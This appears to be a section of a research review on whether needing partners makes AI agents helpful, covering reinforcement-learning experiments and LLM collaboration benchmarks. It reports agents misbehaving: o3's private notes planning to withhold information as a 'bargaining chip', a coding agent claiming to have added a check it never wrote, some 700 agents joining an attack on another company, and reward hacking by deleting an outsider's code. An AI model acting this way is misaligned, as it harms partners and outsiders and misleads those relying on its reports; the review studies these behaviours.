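*Value Internalization* (2024) describes a red agent that earns reward from a "caregiver" when a green agent reaches its goal. A boulder blocks the green agent's path, and only the red agent can move it. When the caregiver left and the reward stopped, an ordinary red agent gradually unlearned moving the boulder, but one that had learned an internal version of the caregiver's reward kept clearing paths in new environments.

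This shows how an agent can keep helping after the reward that first led it to help has ended. But the caregiver had rewarded the red agent specifically for the green agent's success, so the experiment does not show that needing a partner makes an agent helpful. The red agent also kept receiving an internal reward for helping.

Predicting a partner well is also not enough to make an agent help. *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (2026) supports Yoshida and Man's finding that seeing a partner's need leads to help only when that need is coupled to the agent's own. Its agent was simpler than theirs, and the result held in both a one-step task and a longer rescue task. An agent like Zhang and colleagues' might therefore recognise that a partner is in trouble and not help.

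*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes agents trained on a very wide range of games in a simulated three-dimensional world. In one test, an agent had to move either of two spheres to a certain floor, while another agent needed one of the spheres elsewhere. With more training, agents more often took the sphere that the other did not need, even though this did not raise their average reward. They had never trained against these partners. This looks like a general habit of avoiding conflict, but it required no sacrifice, because the spheres were equally far away.

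The second test was a version of Chicken. As training went on, agents cooperated more with copies of themselves, but they tended to dominate partners taken from very early in training. The paper suggests that less capable agents may be harder to cooperate with and may also be easier to exploit.

### General rules and conditional ones

The best argument for expecting agents to be generally helpful rests on the success of varied training. An agent's network and training time are limited, so it cannot memorise a separate routine for each of 10¹⁷ kitchens, and learning one rule that works in all of them is easier. If helping a partner is rewarded in nearly every situation the agent meets, the easiest rule to learn may be to help, and the agent may then help even where it isn't rewarded.

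However, an agent can also learn when to help. Like the hunter who helps only useful companions, an agent that helps only when it needs its partner does better than one that always helps. If it needs its partner in nine out of ten training situations, and helping in the tenth reduces its reward by 1, helping selectively raises its average reward by 0.1 per situation. Training will therefore tend to favour selective helping if the agent can tell the situations apart. For the hunter, the effort of thinking could cancel that gain, but a trained network usually runs the same calculation whether or not it helps, so the main disadvantage of being selective is the extra training needed to learn the difference.

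Agents can learn to detect differences between partners from slight cues. Zhang and colleagues found that their agent's internal state came to reflect how skilled its partner was, and that this affected what it did. In one situation, the nearer of two pots needed two more onions and the other needed one. The agent put its onion in the nearer pot when a skilled partner could add the last one, but more often finished the other pot itself when its partner was unskilled. Jha and colleagues' agents also needed a memory of earlier steps to learn well. Memory that helps an agent adapt to a new partner could also help it recognise when it does not need that partner.

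When cooperation is always required, an agent that helps unconditionally and one that helps selectively earn the same reward, so training favours neither behaviour. An agent trained this way may keep helping out of habit when it first gets the chance to refuse. But if it is still learning from its own reward, each act of help that lowers that reward will weaken the habit.

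## Language-model agents in tasks that require joint action

A language-model agent starts its first joint task with habits learned from human writing, unlike the cooks in the reinforcement-learning experiments. Researchers therefore have to separate the effects of joint training from what the agent would have done without it.

Suppose a developer trains a model on tasks that need a partner, and the share of trials in which it gives up points to help a stranger rises from 60 to 75 percent. Practice of any kind may have caused part of that rise. If a control copy that practised on versions of the tasks that one agent can complete alone rises from 60 to 72 percent, needing a partner accounts for only 3 of the 15 points. (The trials could be those in the battery for the two foragers.)

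Most research on language-model agents asks an earlier question, which is how well they work together when nobody has trained them to do so.

### Kitchens and mazes for two

*Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2025) adapts the Overcooked game so that neither cook can finish a dish alone. One cook has the ingredients, a chopping board and a blender, while the other has a pot, an oven and the place to deliver the dish. Only one of them knows the recipe, so they have to talk as well as pass food across a counter. The 30 tasks have six levels of difficulty, set by how many collaborative actions they need.

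GPT-4o, the best of the ten models overall, completed 94 percent of attempts at level 1, 68 percent at level 3 and 4 percent at level 6. Ten people who played through the same interface were nearly perfect at every level. Most of the larger models were better at carrying out a partner's requests than at making useful requests.

The models also did worse on collaborative actions that came late in a recipe. Most of the decline disappeared when the same actions came at the beginning, so much of the difficulty may have been keeping track of a long procedure, which would also be hard for an agent cooking alone. The tasks have no solo version that would test this explanation. The models are also old, so their failures at level 6 are weak evidence about current models.

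*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) used mazes, which make it easier to compare joint work with solo work. Two agents each had a map of the same six-by-six maze with about half the cells hidden, and they had to agree on every move. The same model also solved mazes alone, with either the full map or both partial maps. The solo version with both partial maps shows how much of any drop in performance comes from combining the information in them rather than from working with a partner.

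About half of the 32 models were nearly perfect with the full map. About a third did significantly worse with two half-maps, and nearly all did worse when they had to work with a copy of themselves. Performance fell most for distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones.

In one failed attempt, the first agent gave positions as row and column, while the second gave them as column and row. Neither agent noticed the mismatch because the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order. The self-play agents that collided with unfamiliar partners had learned conflicting conventions. Two copies of a language model have learned the same things, but they can still fail because they have no convention for this maze and neither clearly proposes one.

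A good opening message can prevent this. When o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1-mini, the pair averaged 0.77 if o3 went first and 0.62 if it went second, where 1 means reaching the goal. A single opening message from o3 also substantially improved the results of two weaker models that then continued without it. Bringing in o3 later helped less, perhaps because it tended to copy the loose style of the conversation it joined.

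*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang et al., 2026) extended the method to 32 puzzles and 11 models. The weakest models lost about half of their solo score when they worked in pairs, and more capable models lost steadily less. Paired with copies of themselves, GPT-5 averaged 0.93 and GPT-4.1-nano averaged 0.35. Paired with each other, they scored 0.71 when GPT-5 went first and 0.76 when it went second, so letting the stronger model lead is not always an advantage.

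### Coding in pairs

Programmers often work on the same files at the same time, and their changes can clash. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 tasks built around this problem. In each task, two agents are each assigned one feature to add to their own copy of the same program. They can exchange messages but cannot see each other's work. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes and test both features.

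Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents, with each agent building one of two features, succeeded on about 25 percent of tasks, roughly half as often as a single agent that built both. Working in pairs is facultative, or optional, because one agent can do the whole job. But once the researchers have split the work, neither agent can succeed if the other's changes break the program.

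The agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages. The messages made their edits clash less often but did not significantly improve their success rate. In one case, two agents agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed which values their code should use, so the merged program failed. Planning early helped to avoid clashes, which occurred in 29 percent of runs where an agent sent a plan in its first turn and in 52 percent of the others.

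Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42 percent, an agent had been clear about its plans and its partner acted as if it hadn't been told. In 32 percent, an agent failed to do what it had promised. One agent promised to add a check to the code and later said it had, but the check was missing from the merged program. The agent had nothing to gain from this, because the missing check could make both agents fail, though the same behavior between people might look like bad faith.

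On a set of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. Some decline is expected if each extra agent brings another feature that has to work. But if each agent's chance of doing its own part were independent of the others' and stayed the same as the group grew, the rates for three and four agents would be about 57 and 47 percent. The larger drop suggests that agents interfered with one another.

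The loss from pairing may depend on how the pair organises its work as well as on the model. *Relic* (2026) reports a test of the newer Claude Opus 4.6 on 47 pairs of features from CooperBench. A single agent completed 26, while two agents in the standard set-up completed 13, so pairing still halved the number of successes even with a stronger model. With Relic, a system for organising teams of agents, two agents completed 28. The loss had disappeared, though the difference between 28 and 26 is too small to show that two agents are better than one.

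Some models score higher in a team than alone. In *TeamBench* (2026), where each agent has a fixed role and its own workspace, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 20 points from working in a team, and GPT-5.4 gained almost 16. Claude Opus 4.7, which scored highest both alone and in a team, gained only about 2 points, and Gemma 4 31B lost almost 6. The models that gained most had low solo scores. Chance may explain part of this pattern, since a model whose solo score was unluckily low will seem to improve in a team.

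### Whether current models still lose

In some settings, newer models' success rates fall less than older models' as the number of agents grows. *CoCoBench* (2026) tests agents that plan physical tasks in a simulated world. Average success across all the models tested fell from 48.8 percent with two agents to 43.1 percent with four. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly steady, while InternVL3.5-8B, a small open model, fell from 16.9 to 7.7 percent.

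*MECoBench* (2026) tests models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on similar simulated tasks. It compares one agent on "parallel" tasks with two agents on "sequential" tasks, which require collaboration. Success was generally lower on the sequential tasks. But the two kinds of task differ in more than the need for a partner, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much the need to collaborate reduces success.

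*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tests 18 models, including some of the most recent (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon), on 240 tasks each, with other language models as partners. Every model passed most of the baseline tasks, but scores fell by 20.2 to 46.6 points when a teammate created a problem. Current models can therefore often work with a partner that behaves well, but they are much less reliable when a partner behaves badly. This comparison does not measure how well the models would have done alone.

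### Why the conversations fail

Sun, Wang and colleagues looked for the causes in the pairs' conversations. They identified four steps that successful pairs took more often than failed ones:

1. The agents state only facts that one of them can actually see.
2. At least one agent asks its partner a specific question.
3. Before deciding, an agent sets out what both of them know.
4. The partner works through the proposed answer again instead of just accepting it.

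When Sun, Wang and colleagues added instructions for all four steps, pairs recovered about 38 percent of what they had lost by working together (95 percent confidence interval roughly 24 to 52 percent). Since a few sentences of advice closed part of the gap, the models evidently had some of the necessary skills but had not used them.

More turns of conversation do not necessarily help models work together. *MT-PingEval* (Eisenstein, Huot and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of models games in which each had private information, such as a picture, that the other needed. Each player could write a fixed amount of text, divided over 2, 4, 8 or 16 turns. Results mostly stayed the same or got worse with more turns, even though players could always have spread the same message over several turns. In the games where one player had to pick out a picture the other described, models often guessed too soon.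 Even Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four turns on average in one such game when allowed 16.

How well agents act together also depends on what they tell each other. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that name the action they favour with agents that also give probabilities. For example, three pieces of evidence might each raise or lower the chance that an action is right, by 20, 15 and 10 points, with neither agent able to work out all three effects alone. If the agents only name their favoured action, the first piece of evidence determines their choice. The partner may find that the second points the other way, but 15 points cannot outweigh 20, so it names the same action and the first agent never learns what it found. The pair therefore chooses wrongly whenever the two smaller effects both oppose the largest, which happens a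 quarter of the time. If the agents exchange exact probabilities, each can work out what the other has learned.

In the maze task, having language models state probabilities was often no more useful than having them name an action, because the models' probabilities were biased. Correcting the bias consistently improved the pairs' decisions.

All these problems could arise between agents that were completely devoted to each other. Good results would not show that the agents were devoted, just as they do not for the cooks who share every reward.

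### Help that costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tried to separate willingness to help from skill. Ten agents running the same model hold 100 pieces of information between them. Each agent always has two tasks to complete, and each task needs four pieces chosen at random, so an agent can almost never finish one alone. A public list shows who holds what. Agents can request pieces and send copies for free, but each earns revenue only from the tasks it submits. Their instructions are to cooperate and to maximise the group's total revenue.

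Over 20 rounds, agents that request everything they need and send everything others request complete about 204 tasks. Yadav and colleagues also ran two versions that automate part of the exchange. In one, a program makes all the requests, which tests whether the models send what others need. In the other, a program answers every request, which tests whether they can do the rest of the job. The table gives the results for six of the eight models, as percentages of the 204 tasks:

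| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash sent what others needed but was poor at requesting pieces and submitting tasks. o3 was good at requesting and submitting but poor at sending. This may have been deliberate, since 39 percent of its private notes contained explicit plans to withhold information or bargain with it. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The notes of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 contained no such plans. An agent that reciprocates might sensibly wait to receive a favour before returning it, but if ten agents all wait, none of them can finish a task.

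The results for o3-mini and GPT-5-mini are harder to interpret. Both completed far fewer tasks when requests were automatic than when they had to make their own. Reluctance to share does not explain why extra requests would reduce their output, and o3-mini had answered about 95 percent of requests in the ordinary version. The large number of automatic requests may have confused these models or made them less likely to share. Yadav and colleagues attribute the results to a lack of cooperation, but the evidence is stronger for o3, whose notes match its behaviour.

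When senders received a tenth of a task's value for every piece they shared, o3's output almost tripled, from 34 tasks to about 100. Telling the agents exactly what to do raised output by 83 percent. The payment may not have made o3 more concerned for the other agents, because an agent that cared only about its own revenue would respond the same way.

The agents in this experiment needed one another for almost every task, yet groups of different models completed between 6 and 79 percent of what was possible. They had the same instructions and no joint training, so the differences must come from how their developers had built and trained them. Sharing never required an agent to give anything up, but needing partners was evidently still not enough to make every model share. The lack of sacrifice also makes the high scores weak evidence of prosociality. The eight models all date from 2025 or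 earlier, and newer ones might behave differently.

### Unfamiliar partners and outsiders

In the Concordia contest, language-model agents faced unfamiliar partners in situations where their interests partly conflicted. The contest built on the earlier Melting Pot contest but used text-based worlds. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports that some agents did well in particular scenarios, but few did well across settings with different structures and social conditions.

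An agent's success in one setting therefore poorly predicted how it would do in another. Even if the agents had a general disposition to cooperate, it was not enough to produce good results in every setting. But a cooperative agent can also fail because it misjudges a new situation, and, as in Melting Pot, one cannot tell from a good score why an agent cooperated.

Agents that cooperate with one another can also disregard and harm people outside the group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), examined an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and some 700 joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face. The incident was not a test of whether training agents to depend on one another makes them more or less considerate.

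### Training language models together

Khatua and colleagues found that good conversations between agents were rare, but in successful runs they saw agents divide the work, agree on who would edit which lines, and settle disagreements by offering each other a clear choice between plans. They suggest that reinforcement learning could strengthen these habits by rewarding pairs whose merged code works. That reward would also strengthen any other behavior that helps the code pass its tests. For example, if a third programmer's work kept causing clashes, a pair could earn the reward by deleting it.

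Other training aims to teach skills that make an agent a more reliable partner. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025) uses collaborative self-play to teach models to recognise what they know and don't know. An agent that can do this should be less likely to make up a wall in a maze that is half hidden from it. But it could still refuse to give up anything for an outsider, or be honest only when that helps its team.

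Davidson and colleagues mention two studies from 2025 that used reinforcement learning to make models better at collaborating with people. Other language models simulated the people. In that kind of training, one party serves the other, so a model could learn to find out what its user wants without becoming more considerate towards anyone else.

Shi and colleagues trained small neural networks, with the same basic design as a language model, directly on the maze task and then compared ways for them to communicate. They measured how well pairs combined their information to choose moves. The mazes contained no outsider to help or harm, so better choices are evidence only of better coordination.

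It therefore remains unclear whether training language models to depend on one another would change how they treat outsiders. Researchers could test this by adding a third programmer to the coding tasks, whose feature breaks unless one of the pair spends some of its limited actions on a repair. The pair would need to be able to succeed without making the repair. Researchers could then count the repairs before and after joint training, and compare these counts with those for a copy that had practised coding by itself.
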